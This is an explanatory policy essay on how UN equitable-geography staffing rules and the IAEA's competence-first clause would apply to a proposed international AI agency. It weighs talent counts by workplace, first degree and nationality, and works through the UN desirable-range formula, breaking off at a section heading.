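# Geographic staffing quotas in an international AI agency when expertise is concentrated in a few countries

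## What the UN staffing rule requires and why AI makes it hard to follow

Under the United Nations principle of equitable geographical distribution, an organisation should draw its staff from as wide a range of member states as possible, subject to competence. The UN Secretariat and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites, both recruit under this principle. Governments and researchers have proposed an international AI agency, an intergovernmental body that would test frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), set rules for it or verify agreements about it. If the agency followed UN practice, it would have to recruit widely among the UN's 193 member states, but the skills it needs are much less widely spread. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*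 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the United States and China as the centres of most frontier AI development.

### Whom an international secretariat answers to

An international secretariat is the standing staff of an intergovernmental organisation. It writes the reports, runs the programmes and, in a body like the IAEA, carries out the inspections. Unlike the diplomats in the organisation's assemblies, the staff may not speak for their governments.

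That separation rests on Article 100 of the UN Charter, printed in the United Nations' *Chapter XV*. The Secretary-General and the staff may not seek or accept instructions from any government or other outside authority. Member states agree to respect the "exclusively international character" of the staff's responsibilities and not to try to influence the staff in their work. A Brazilian economist in the Secretariat therefore works for the Secretary-General and has no duty in that job to the Brazilian government. The Secretary-General appoints the staff under regulations that the General Assembly sets. *The Secretariat of the United Nations* gives the Secretariat's size in 2018 as about 35,000 people at more than 210 locations.

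Although UN staff do not represent their countries, the General Assembly gave reasons for considering nationality in recruitment in its first resolution on the subject, in 1947. The United Nations' *Assessment of the system of desirable ranges* (2018) summarises them. The Assembly wanted to avoid "undue predominance of national practices" and to let the Secretariat benefit from the cultures and technical competence of all the members. It therefore defended wide recruitment partly as a way to get more competent staff, an argument missing from the common view that considering geography lowers competence.

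### Competence first, geography second

Article 101(3) of the UN Charter sets the staffing rule. It makes "the necessity of securing the highest standards of efficiency, competence, and integrity" the "paramount consideration" in employing staff and setting their conditions of service. It also requires "due regard" for the importance of recruiting "on as wide a geographical basis as possible".

*The Secretariat of the United Nations* quotes an interpretation from the Application for Review of Judgment No. 333, a staff case that reached the International Court of Justice, under which a paramount consideration is one that normally gets greater weight than any other. It is therefore not the only consideration. The word "normally" also leaves some room for exceptions, and the Charter does not specify how much.

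When two candidates are equally good, a recruiter may prefer the one whose country has no nationals on the staff. When a candidate falls short of the required standard, nationality cannot make up the difference. The hard case is when both candidates qualify but one is plainly better. A recruiter who reads "highest standards" as a threshold may still choose the weaker candidate on geographical grounds, but one who reads it as a ranking may not. Much of the argument about geography in technical bodies is over which reading is right. The two readings differ in practice only where many people meet the threshold. If only three people in the world can do a job and all three hold the same passport, both readings lead to the same appointment.

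The IAEA's founders wrote a stricter version of the rule into Article VII.D of the agency's Statute, which differs from the Charter in three ways. It requires "technical competence" where the Charter requires only "competence". It introduces the geographical clause with the words "Subject to this consideration", which makes explicit the order of priority that a reader of the Charter has to infer from "paramount" and "due regard". It also requires recruiters to pay due regard to members' contributions to the agency, a requirement the Charter lacks.

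This last addition changes which regions count as underrepresented. In its *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025), the IAEA compares each region's share of professional staff with its share of contributions to the regular budget. Only two regions fall short on that measure, the Far East by 52 staff members and North America by 31. Africa does not fall short, although its 11.5 per cent of professional staff is close to North America's 11.0. But the General Conference, where all member states are represented, has asked the Director General to hire more people from developing countries, who made up 34.9 per cent of regular professional staff in June 2025. The agency is therefore trying to satisfy two ideas of fairness at once. These would conflict more in an AI agency that copied the clause if its largest contributors were also the leading AI states, because the contribution test and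 the competence test would then favour the same nationals.

Even after decades of recruiting widely, a technical body can lack professional staff from many of its member states. In June 2025, 72 of the IAEA's 180 member states had no national in a regular professional post.

### Four arrangements that people call quotas

Newspapers and diplomats use "quota" for several different arrangements, and an argument against one of them often fails against another.

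A *desirable range* is the band of posts within which a member state counts as adequately represented. The UN introduced the idea in 1948 and now calculates each band from membership, budget contributions and population. A country below the lower limit is underrepresented, a country with no nationals in the relevant posts is unrepresented, and a country above the upper limit is overrepresented. According to the Secretary-General's 2018 assessment, the band is a guideline for recruitment priorities and does not distribute posts to member states. At the end of 2017, the calculation started from 3,600 posts, roughly a tenth of the Secretariat's workforce. It excludes language posts. Translators and interpreters enter through competitive examinations open to all nationals, whatever their country's representation, because the UN wants to guarantee the quality of the work. An AI agency could cite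 this as a precedent for exempting some specialist posts from geographical counting.

A *hard quota* is a binding number or share of posts reserved for a country or region, or a binding cap. Neither Article 101(3) nor Article VII.D creates one. Suppose an AI agency's statute reserved ten of its hundred model-testing posts for nationals of African states. If only six qualified Africans applied, the agency would have to leave four posts empty or lower its standard, either of which would hurt its work. Under a desirable range, it would fill the four posts with candidates from elsewhere, and African states would remain underrepresented.

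A *reserved seat* is a place on a governing or advisory body, not a staff post. The IAEA's member states, for example, elect twenty governors to its Board in fixed numbers by region, including five from Latin America, four from Africa, four from Western Europe and one from the Far East, and two more from wider groups of regions. The outgoing Board also designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", along with the most advanced member in any region that those ten leave out. Governors vote on behalf of their states, which no staff member can lawfully do, so the IAEA could give technically advanced states a privileged place on the Board without favouring their nationals for staff posts. Expert panels fall between a board and a staff. The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members from all regions who, according to UN News in *L'ONU crée deux mécanismes pour promouvoir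 la coopération en matière de gouvernance* (2025), serve in a personal capacity.

An *informal claim* arises when a government treats a particular senior post as its own and the head of the organisation goes along, though no legal text supports the claim. Formally, the Secretary-General appoints the staff, but one of the two main subjects of Meron's (1982) study of Article 101 is the erosion of the Secretary-General's independent power over senior appointments. Desirable ranges do little to expose informal claims because a director and a junior officer each count as one post. The Secretary-General gave the General Assembly options for weighting posts by salary in 2005 and again in 2010, but the Assembly adopted none of them.

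### An agency that does not yet exist

No international AI agency of the kind described here exists. The closest is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026; Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Its founders include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. The Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives its aims as cooperation, governance and the orderly development of AI, and mentions no role in testing models or verifying agreements.

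A proposal closer to an inspecting agency came two months later, from Finland and Norway. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) launched on 21 September with the support of 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the same office's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The leaders asked UN members to consider founding an institution that would write standards, make verification possible, and convene states once an AI system passes an agreed level of capability. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, likened it to the IAEA, as Anews reported in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The call itself creates no agency and does not define that level of capability. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories, as the Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders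 call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The call therefore lacked the backing of the United States and China, the two countries with the most frontier expertise to lend.

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk within a year, with "independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). It is still undecided who would provide that oversight. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* described the division of labour among the UN, standards bodies, national governments and independent evaluators as unsettled.

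### What the staff would do

The staffing problem depends on what work the agency does. *Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) distinguishes four roles for an AI institution (coordinator, analyser, developer and investigator) and treats its human capacity as a design choice separate from its purpose and membership. Stix also warns that institutions are hard to change once they exist, which is a reason to think about the staffing rule before a treaty fixes it. The work proposed for an international agency falls into four kinds.

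Testing frontier models means probing them for dangerous abilities and for ways around their safeguards, ideally before release. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already do this under voluntary agreements with the major laboratories. Accascina's opinion article *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (2026) points out that no multilateral body has technical staff able to examine a laboratory's work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a path on which the national institutes run the first evaluations and then share data and testing. Common safeguards, compliance monitoring and trial audits of data centres come later. On that path, the early testers would be employees of national governments, whom a rule like Article 100 would not cover.

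*Verifying agreements* may be even more demanding. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (total arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of advanced AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips and the skill to tell whether a cluster was running an existing model or training a new one. Better instruments might one day reduce the need for such inspectors, but in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart judged many of the ideal technical solutions not yet feasible. They argued that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, could often take their place, which makes verification depend more heavily on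 the inspectors. Someone must also try to defeat the verification tools before a cheating state does, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which builds on an IAEA framework, includes such adversarial testing in its programme of work.

Drafting technical rules takes both scarce and common skills. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a body that would set safety standards through multilateral negotiation, certify compliance and audit contested cases. Some of its staff would have to know what a test can and cannot detect. Many more countries can supply people to negotiate, write the legal text and compare it with national law.

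*Helping countries build capacity* has the widest pool of candidates. The IAEA's functions under its Statute include the exchange and training of scientists, and under the September call, countries in every region should have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Teachers of advanced evaluation methods would be scarce, but it would be easier to find people who know a country's universities, ministries and languages, most of whom would come from the countries receiving the help.

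The shortage is therefore mainly in testing and verification, with a smaller share in rule-drafting. The posts that need hands-on frontier skill form the agency's *technical core*. Its size would depend on the mandate, and comparison with the IAEA is only a partial guide. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, found that most analyses that borrow functions from the IAEA also stress how much the two fields differ, including in the prominence of non-state actors in AI. The agency would therefore have to compete for staff with private companies as well as governments.

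### What the design has to weigh

A staffing rule for such an agency must account for four considerations. *Competence* is whether the staff can do the technical work. *Legitimacy* is whether states, including those with no frontier laboratory, accept the agency's authority and findings. Guterres told the Shanghai conference in July that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" cannot govern the technology. *Global South representation* covers whether nationals of developing countries, as a group, hold posts, how senior those posts are, and what effect they have on the agency's work. *Security* is whether people from rival states can handle sensitive material without passing it to their home countries. The IAEA Statute already forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn on duty, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information as a risk of their own verification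 scheme.

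## Counting the candidates: where AI expertise is and whose nationals hold it

Setting a quota for the technical core requires a count, by nationality, of the people who could do the work. The published counts instead cover people who write AI research papers, and the headline figures usually sort them by the country where they work, while a UN-style staffing rule sorts people by nationality. The two methods can give very different results, because many of the researchers who work in the United States grew up and studied elsewhere.

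### Workplace, nationality and first degree

Analysts can assign a researcher to a country by workplace, citizenship or origin. For origin, they normally use the country of the first university degree, because CVs list degrees but seldom citizenship.

The country Kaiming He is counted under depends on the measure used. According to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took a doctorate in Hong Kong and joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. There he co-wrote the paper on deep residual learning, whose central idea is used in almost all generative AI models. He now has a tenured post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Counting by first degree always places him in China, while counting by workplace places him in China during his time at Microsoft and in the United States today.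 Counting by employer's headquarters would have placed him in the United States even when he worked in Beijing. An international agency would need to know his citizenship, which a list of degrees and employers does not give.

The country of a researcher's first degree is a rough substitute for citizenship, and it errs in both directions. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI researchers until 2025, noted in an early study (2019) that this measure counts people born in China as American if they went to the United States as undergraduates. It used the location of a researcher's high school instead where it could find one. Naturalisation causes the opposite error. A woman who left Shanghai with a degree at 22 and became an American citizen at 40 is still Chinese in a count by origin, but an agency would count her as American.

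Citizenship data are rare, but the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that people without US citizenship made up nearly half of those completing AI-relevant doctorates at US institutions. That figure covers only new graduates, some of whom will have changed citizenship since.

### What the counts of conference authors found

Most of the AI talent figures in circulation come from one annual conference, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* explains how the best-known series began. The researchers drew random samples of accepted papers, 175 papers with 675 authors for 2019 and 186 papers with 867 authors for 2022. They used LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources to record each author's first degree, graduate degree, present workplace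 and the country of the employer's headquarters. Someone at Tencent's American office was therefore recorded as working in the USA for an employer headquartered in China. The margin of error was 7 percentage points for the whole sample and wider for any group within it.

In MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), the share of authors with a Chinese first degree rose from 29 per cent in 2019 to 47 per cent in 2022. MacroPolo also describes 42 per cent of top researchers as "foreign nationals" working in another country. It recorded degrees and employers but not citizenship, so "foreign nationals" means people working outside the country of their first degree. A reader designing a staffing rule could easily take the term literally.

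*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, followed up 100 of the 675 authors in the 2019 sample who had a first degree from China and worked at a US institution. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had moved to other countries. Because the study covers only people who had settled in the United States by 2019, it does not show whether younger Chinese researchers still come. The longer the researchers in the study stay, the more of them have had time to naturalise, which makes a first degree a less reliable guide to nationality for an agency applying a staffing quota.

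The largest count is Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026 to continue the series after MacroPolo closed. Ma and Yang traced the careers of about 40 per cent of the 25,677 authors whose 5,823 papers NeurIPS accepted in 2025. According to Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, the data came from OpenReview, where authors submit papers and report their own career histories. The team processed these histories with AI tools and had people check the results. The sample is much bigger than MacroPolo's but leaves out anyone without a full profile.

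The Economist separately counted researchers at the same conference, applying MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. La Nación's *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA* carries the magazine's article in Spanish, and VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu* gives the results by country of first degree.

| Count | Authors traced | Working in US | Working in China | First degree in US | First degree in China |
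|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacroPolo, 2019 papers | 675 | 59% | 11% | 20% | 29% |
| MacroPolo, 2022 papers | 867 | 42% | 28% | – | 47% |
| Carnegie Endowment, 2022 papers | 3,153 | 46% | 27% | 20% | 46% |
| The Economist, 2025 papers | almost 4,000 | 32% | 37% | 12% | 51% |
| Carnegie Endowment, 2025 papers | 10,280 | 34% | 41% | 13% | 57% |

In both counts of the 2025 papers, more authors work in China than in the United States, and far more earned their first degree in China. The counts differ by six percentage points on China's share of first degrees. One possible reason is that authors educated in China more often keep complete OpenReview profiles, which would raise their share in the Carnegie sample, but nobody has published a test of this.

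The counts also differ on the share of top researchers at US organisations who graduated from Chinese universities. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise politics* cites 38 per cent for 2022. The Economist's figure for 2025 is about 35 per cent, which suggests a small fall, but the Carnegie Endowment reports a rise of four points over the same years. Given the size of the earlier samples, it would be unwise to rely on the direction of that change.

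Counts from later conferences may be harder to compare with earlier ones. On 23 March 2026 NeurIPS published a handbook that appeared to bar authors from institutions under US sanctions (The Wire China, *The AI Science Separation*, 2026). The organisers withdrew the rule four days later and apologised. By then Chinese professional bodies had cut funding for scientists applying to attend and called for a boycott. If many Chinese researchers now submit their papers elsewhere, the next count will show fewer of them even if none has changed jobs.

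### Where the 37 per cent comes from

City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reported that around 37 per cent of the world's top AI researchers "are now based in China". The number comes from The Economist's sample of 600 papers, so "the world's top AI researchers" means people whose papers one conference accepted in one year. The Economist wrote that they work at Chinese organisations, which is a little different from being in China, since Tencent, for example, has an American office.

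Neither version measures nationality. As an estimate of the Chinese share of possible recruits, 37 per cent is well below The Economist's own figure by first degree, 51 per cent. The workplace figure of 32 per cent probably overstates the American share, since only 12 per cent of authors took a first degree in the United States.

### The same researchers counted by workplace and by first degree

The Carnegie data allow a fuller comparison because they give numbers of people as well as percentages. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* reports that 5,903 of the 10,280 researchers took a first degree in China, 1,369 in the United States and 411 in India. Carnegie Endowment reports that between degree and job, the United States gained a net 2,145 people and China lost 1,729. Adding each country's net change to its number of first-degree graduates gives the number working there.

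| Country | First degree there | Net movement | Working there |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,369 (13%) | +2,145 | 3,514 (34%) |
| China | 5,903 (57%) | −1,729 | 4,174 (41%) |
| India | 411 (4%) | a loss | between about 41 and 411 |

The figure for people working in India is a range because the number who moved there is unstated. Only 10 per cent of the 411, about 41 people, stayed in India. More people left than arrived, so the total must be below 411.

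If an agency filled 100 posts in its technical core in proportion to this pool, it would expect to hire 34 Americans and 41 Chinese based on where people work. Based on where they took their first degree, it would expect to hire 13 Americans, 57 Chinese and four Indians. If member states proposed a cap of 20 posts per country, American negotiators using the workplace figures would think they stood to lose 14 posts. By first degree, the United States would lose none, and China would be the only one of the three countries to lose posts.

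The true American share by nationality probably lies somewhere between, and simple arithmetic shows how wide the gap is. About 34 per cent of the researchers working in the United States took their first degree there, so about 2,300 studied elsewhere first. Let *n* be the fraction of those 2,300 who have become US citizens, and treat everyone with an American first degree as a citizen. The US share of the pool is then

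(1,369 + 2,300*n*) ÷ 10,280, or about 13 + 22*n* per cent.

The American share is 13 per cent if none of them has naturalised, about 24 per cent if half have, and about 36 per cent if all have. The assumption about American degrees raises the estimate somewhat, because foreign students also take first degrees in the United States. The data give no figure for *n*, the naturalised share, so a negotiator cannot yet say whether Americans make up an eighth of the pool or a third.

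### Why the totals vary so widely

Counts that extend beyond conference authors give much larger totals, which depend on who qualifies as a researcher. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,460 in India, 48,520 in Germany and 34,370 in the United Kingdom. Digital Science, a data company whose figures 凤凰网 quotes, counts only 14,000 active AI researchers in the United States, about a sixteenth as many, and 51,000 in China. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (Zhang, 2025) reports a similar total for China, 52,000 in 2024.

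The figures in the AI Index come from a company called Zeki, which identifies people from visible output such as research papers, data deposits and new models. Its data exclude China. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025) says Zeki's own report of the previous year covered about 800,000 people in 115 countries, also excluding China. The Indian Express' *India has 50K-strong AI talent pool but leads world in net outflows* (2026) said that India had the world's second-largest pool of AI authors and inventors, but that ranking includes only the countries Zeki covered. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* says the United States is home to more AI talent than any other country. If that claim rests on the same data, it too applies only to the countries covered.

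A country may also have many AI researchers but few who are free to take a job. According to Digital Science figures reported by La Nación, 47 per cent of China's active AI researchers are students, compared with 30 per cent in the West. A doctoral student may be an excellent recruit in three years, but an agency that needs an experienced inspector this year cannot appoint a student.

### What conference papers leave out

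Testing a frontier model requires people who know how such models behave, and many of them publish little. The AI Index reports that companies produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2022 but only six of those of 2024, while their share of notable new models kept growing. By 2025 they made more than 90 per cent of notable models, according to The Indian Express. Talent counts based on publications therefore increasingly miss the engineers who train the most capable systems.

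Hindustan Times notes that the Carnegie sample has too many academics and too few people from industry. Ma and Yang say that this skew changes the direction of the results for Europe but not for the United States or China, and they do not discuss India. Even if the direction is right, the size of the Chinese lead may be wrong. Google was the leading institution in the 2022 count, and Peking University leads the 2025 one. Some of that change could come from Google's staff publishing less, and the data cannot separate this from a real shift in where good researchers work.

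The limited data on laboratory staff do not match the conference figures well. The Economist looked at 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15 per cent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, compared with the 35 per cent it found among NeurIPS authors at US institutions. The GPT-5 list includes marketing, design and management staff, which may account for part of the difference. A leaked list suggested that half of the first recruits to Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. Two laboratories in the same country can evidently have very different staffs, and neither list records citizenship.

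Some skills that the technical core needs hardly appear in conference papers, including security testing, model evaluation and the engineering that keeps a training run going across thousands of chips. Much of the testing and evaluation work ends in a confidential report. Counting authors can also include people without the experience the core needs. NeurIPS accepts papers on many technical questions, such as how to compress a model or make it cheaper to run, and an author may be excellent at those without ever having examined a frontier system for dangerous abilities.

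### The pool in India, Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia

India has many people with general AI skills but few elite researchers at home. Its share of the NeurIPS authors in the Carnegie data fell from 6.2 per cent in 2022 to 4 per cent in 2025, but the number of people rose from about 195 to 411 because the sample more than tripled. MacroPolo had reported that a fifth of Indian researchers stayed in India in 2022 and took this as a sign that the country was getting better at keeping them. If India also made up about 6 per cent of MacroPolo's small sample, a fifth is roughly 11 people. In the later and larger count, only 10 per cent stayed, which does not support MacroPolo's conclusion.

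Of the roughly 370 Indian-educated researchers who work abroad, those who have kept Indian citizenship would still count towards India's share of posts, even if the agency hired them in California, although their emigration is a loss to India.

AI expertise is more widely spread below the research elite. The White House found that India produces more graduates with AI-relevant bachelor's degrees than the United States does. The Indian Express, citing the AI Index, reports that Indian LinkedIn users list AI skills at three times the global average rate, while American users list them at twice the average. These skills are self-reported, and a listed skill may mean anything from building models to using a chatbot well. The AI Index also finds that doctorates are less common among leading AI authors and inventors in India and Brazil than elsewhere. Requiring a PhD for every technical post would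 therefore exclude a larger share of candidates in those countries than in others, and might not get the agency better testers.

Evidence on AI expertise in Africa and Latin America is thin. The Carnegie data list nine countries separately and group all others under Europe or the rest of the world, so most developing countries have no figure of their own. Publication counts give a rough idea. Of the AI publications in computer science that Stanford HAI counted for 2024, sub-Saharan Africa accounted for 0.83 per cent, Latin America and the Caribbean for 1.21 per cent, and South Asia for 8.25 per cent, most of it from India. Another 37 per cent had no known country. If those were distributed like the rest, the African share would be about 1.3 per cent and the Latin American share about 1.9 per cent. They may well not be, because one cause is missing or incomplete information about the author's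 institution, which may be more common in some regions than in others.

A region's share of publications also does not measure how many AI experts it has. An agency with 100 technical posts would need only a handful of people from any one region, and even 1 per cent of a large field could include that many qualified candidates. The data do not show whether those candidates have the right skills.

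Singapore differs sharply from the rest of Southeast Asia. The National University of Singapore and Nanyang Technological University rank 13th and 16th among institutions in the Carnegie study. The Swiss business promotion agency GGBA, quoting the AI Index, gives Singapore 109.5 AI researchers and developers per 100,000 people, almost the same as Switzerland and more than twice the British rate. Information on the rest of the region consists mostly of city names. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, use a 2021 source to list Kuala Lumpur, Bangkok and Jakarta among emerging AI hubs, along with Bangalore, Johannesburg, Lagos and São Paulo, but give no head counts. They also report that most countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean remain underrepresented at the leading conferences, and that many universities there lack advanced computers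 and specialised teachers. Poor equipment limits how much researchers can publish, so paper counts probably understate their ability.

### Scarce skills and common ones

The size of the pool depends mainly on what a post requires. Pre-release testing and data centre inspection require skills that are hard to learn without access to an unreleased frontier model or a very large cluster of chips. People learn these skills at the small number of companies and government institutes that have such access. For these posts, the conference figures probably make the pool look larger and more widely spread than it is.

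Other skills are common because universities and ordinary employers in many countries train programmers, statisticians, network security specialists and data-centre engineers. An inspection team needs all of them, and a good security engineer from a bank in Nairobi or São Paulo may need only months of extra training.

Evaluation lies in between, because some strong models are public. Sheehan and Zhuang mention the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi models, which American start-ups now adopt and build on. Anyone with enough computing power can practise testing methods on models like these. They will not learn everything about a frontier laboratory's newest system this way, but because they can practise elsewhere, a lack of experience at such a laboratory is weak evidence that a candidate cannot evaluate models.

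No talent dataset separates these groups, so an agency would have to make its own count, post by post. For a verification post, it could list the tasks, set a practical exercise such as using cluster records to tell a training run from ordinary use, open it to applicants everywhere, and record the citizenship of those who pass. The count would miss people who never applied, perhaps because a laboratory pays them more, but it would measure both nationality and the relevant skill, which the conference data do not. The agency would also have to repeat the count. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* puts China's share of top researchers by workplace at 27.1 per cent in 2022 and 40.6 per cent in 2025. A change that large could make a quota obsolete before most states had ratified the treaty containing it.

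## Calculating each country's share of posts

The UN's formula for desirable ranges does not include expertise. An AI agency that copied it could set its ranges without deciding how many AI researchers each country has, which is convenient because published counts vary widely. But the ranges might bear little relation to the people available to fill the posts.

### From the base figure to the range

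The calculation starts from the base figure, the number of posts to be divided among countries. The UN counts the regular-budget posts in the Professional and higher categories, excludes some, including language posts and temporary assistance, and rounds the total down to the nearest hundred. At the end of 2017 the base figure was 3,600 posts. The United Nations assessment of 2018 shows how the Secretariat then divides them.

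The *membership factor* distributes 40 per cent of the base equally. In 2017 that meant 1,440 posts among 193 states, or 7.46 each, the same for Tuvalu as for China. The *contribution factor* distributes 55 per cent, at that time 1,980 posts, according to the scale of assessments, the table that fixes what percentage of the regular budget each state pays. The *population factor* distributes the remaining 5 per cent, or 180 posts, in proportion to population. A state's midpoint is the sum of the three amounts:

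midpoint = B × (0.40 ÷ N + 0.55*c* + 0.05*p*)

*B* is the base figure, *N* the number of member states, *c* the state's share of the regular budget and *p* its share of the members' total population. In 2017, Brazil received 7.46 posts for membership, 75.70 for its contribution and 5.03 for its population, which gave a midpoint of 88.19. The midpoints of all the states add up to the base figure, so changing the weights can raise one state's midpoint only by lowering another's.

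The range extends 15 per cent either side of the midpoint. For Brazil that was 13 posts each way, so it counted as adequately represented with anything from 75 to 101 nationals in geographical posts. For a state with a midpoint of 7.5, however, 15 per cent is only about one post, and a couple of resignations could change its status. The General Assembly therefore fixed a minimum of 4.8 posts each way, a number that comes from the UN's size in 1988:

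(2,700 × 0.40) ÷ 159 − 2 = 4.8

The base was then 2,700 posts and the UN had 159 members, so the first part of the sum is one state's membership share. The 2 is the lower limit the Assembly had set in an earlier resolution. A tiny state, with almost nothing beyond its membership share, therefore needed two nationals to be within its range. The Assembly also decided that no state's upper limit should be below 14.

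At the end of 2017, 99 of the 193 member states had the same minimum range of 3 to 14 posts. Differences in how much those states paid, or in how many people they had, did not change their range.

### How the weights reached 40, 55 and 5

When the UN introduced desirable ranges in 1948, it calculated them from budget contributions alone. In 1962 the Assembly added membership and population, and it changed the weights several times over the next 26 years. In 1986 it asked the Secretary-General for new calculations that would move membership and contributions towards equal weight. The system that took effect in January 1988 gave membership 40 per cent and contributions 55 per cent, and these weights have not changed since.

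It was not for lack of proposals. Secretaries-General sent the Assembly reports on the subject in 1991, 2002, 2004, 2005, 2010, 2012, 2014 and 2016. A working group of the Assembly's budget committee, the Fifth Committee, said in 1993 that it could not agree on any conclusions. For the reports of 2002, 2004 and 2005, the 2018 assessment notes that "No decision can be found". The Assembly did settle some smaller matters after the reports of 2010 and 2012, such as which staff keep their geographical status and whether posts outside the regular budget should count. (They should not.)

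The 2018 assessment included sixteen combinations of base figure and weights, and the results show how much a country's status depends on the formula. Keeping the base and the weights but recalculating the old minimum for 193 members would have raised the number of states within range from 103 to 116 with no new appointments, mainly because the smallest states would have needed two nationals instead of three. Also raising the membership weight to 55 per cent and cutting the contribution weight to 40 per cent would have brought the number to 130. Giving half the contribution weight to countries that supply troops and police would have reduced it to 96.

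The current budget shares help explain why the weights are so hard to change. With 193 members, an equal share is 0.518 per cent. Moving weight from contributions to membership takes posts from states that pay more than that and gives them to states that pay less. The United Nations' *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), which covers 2025 to 2027, puts 28 states above that share and 165 below it. On today's base of about 5,100 posts, a shift of 15 percentage points would give a very small state about four more posts and the United States about 164 fewer.

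Although 165 countries would probably gain from the proposal, a determined minority would have a good chance of stopping it, because the Fifth Committee looks for consensus on staffing. The losers include the countries that pay most of the UN's bills, as well as India, Brazil and Indonesia, three large members of the Group of 77, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries. According to a United Nations record of the committee's work in the Assembly's seventy-seventh session, the committee had been unable to reach consensus on human resources "in recent years".

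Governments also disagreed about which posts to count. InDepthNews reported that the Group of 77 and China complained that the UN tracked representation over a "far narrower base" than the whole Secretariat. The exclusions were particularly large among junior staff. According to the United Nations' *Overview of human resources management reform for the period 2021–2022* (2023), only 416 of the 1,399 filled posts at the P-2 level, one of the lowest Professional grades, were geographical. A country could therefore have many young professionals in the Secretariat and still appear underrepresented.

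### What resolution 77/278 changed

The Assembly finally agreed on a reform in 2023, in resolution 77/278, and it took effect on 1 January 2024. The United Nations' *Composition of the Secretariat* (2025), a report by the Assembly's advisory committee on budgets, lists three changes, none of which concerns the weights. The base now covers all Professional and higher posts under the regular budget, including those in special political missions and in the peacekeeping operations that this budget funds, but excluding language posts. The Secretariat must recalculate the upper and lower limits every year from the latest base and number of members. The UN will review the whole system every five years.

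Governments may have been able to agree because a bigger base raises every state's midpoint by the same proportion, so none had to accept a smaller share. The enlargement added 1,289 posts at once, an increase of about a third, and the total reached 5,127 by the end of November 2024.

The resolution also ended the old minimum of 4.8 posts. If the Secretariat now uses the update method that it proposed in 2018, a base of 5,100 gives

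(5,100 × 0.40) ÷ 193 − 2 = 8.6

and the smallest states should have a range of about 2 to 19 posts. The published figures fit. In the United Nations' *Состав Секретариата* (2025), the Secretary-General's staffing report for 2024, small countries with no nationals in geographical posts, such as Dominica and Nauru, need two to come within range, where a year earlier they needed three. Kenya offers a check on the width. Its midpoint under the formula is about 13.4, and 8.6 posts either side of that gives 5 to 22, which is the range the UN published for October 2024. The old minimum would have given 9 to 18.

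At the other end of the scale, the US range was 543 to 734, exactly what the formula gives for a 22 per cent share of the budget. China's was 413 to 558. Those ranges were based on the previous scale of assessments, under which China paid about 15 per cent of the budget. It now pays 20.004 per cent, which alone would raise its range to roughly 525 to 710 on the same base of 5,100 posts. The increase of more than a hundred posts at the midpoint would reflect the growth of China's economy relative to others, not the supply of suitable Chinese candidates.

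A larger base can also make a country seem less well represented even when its staff numbers have hardly changed. During 2024, the number of extra nationals needed to reach the lower limit rose by 87 for the United States and 87 for China, largely because the limits had moved.

### The UN formula in an AI agency with 300 posts

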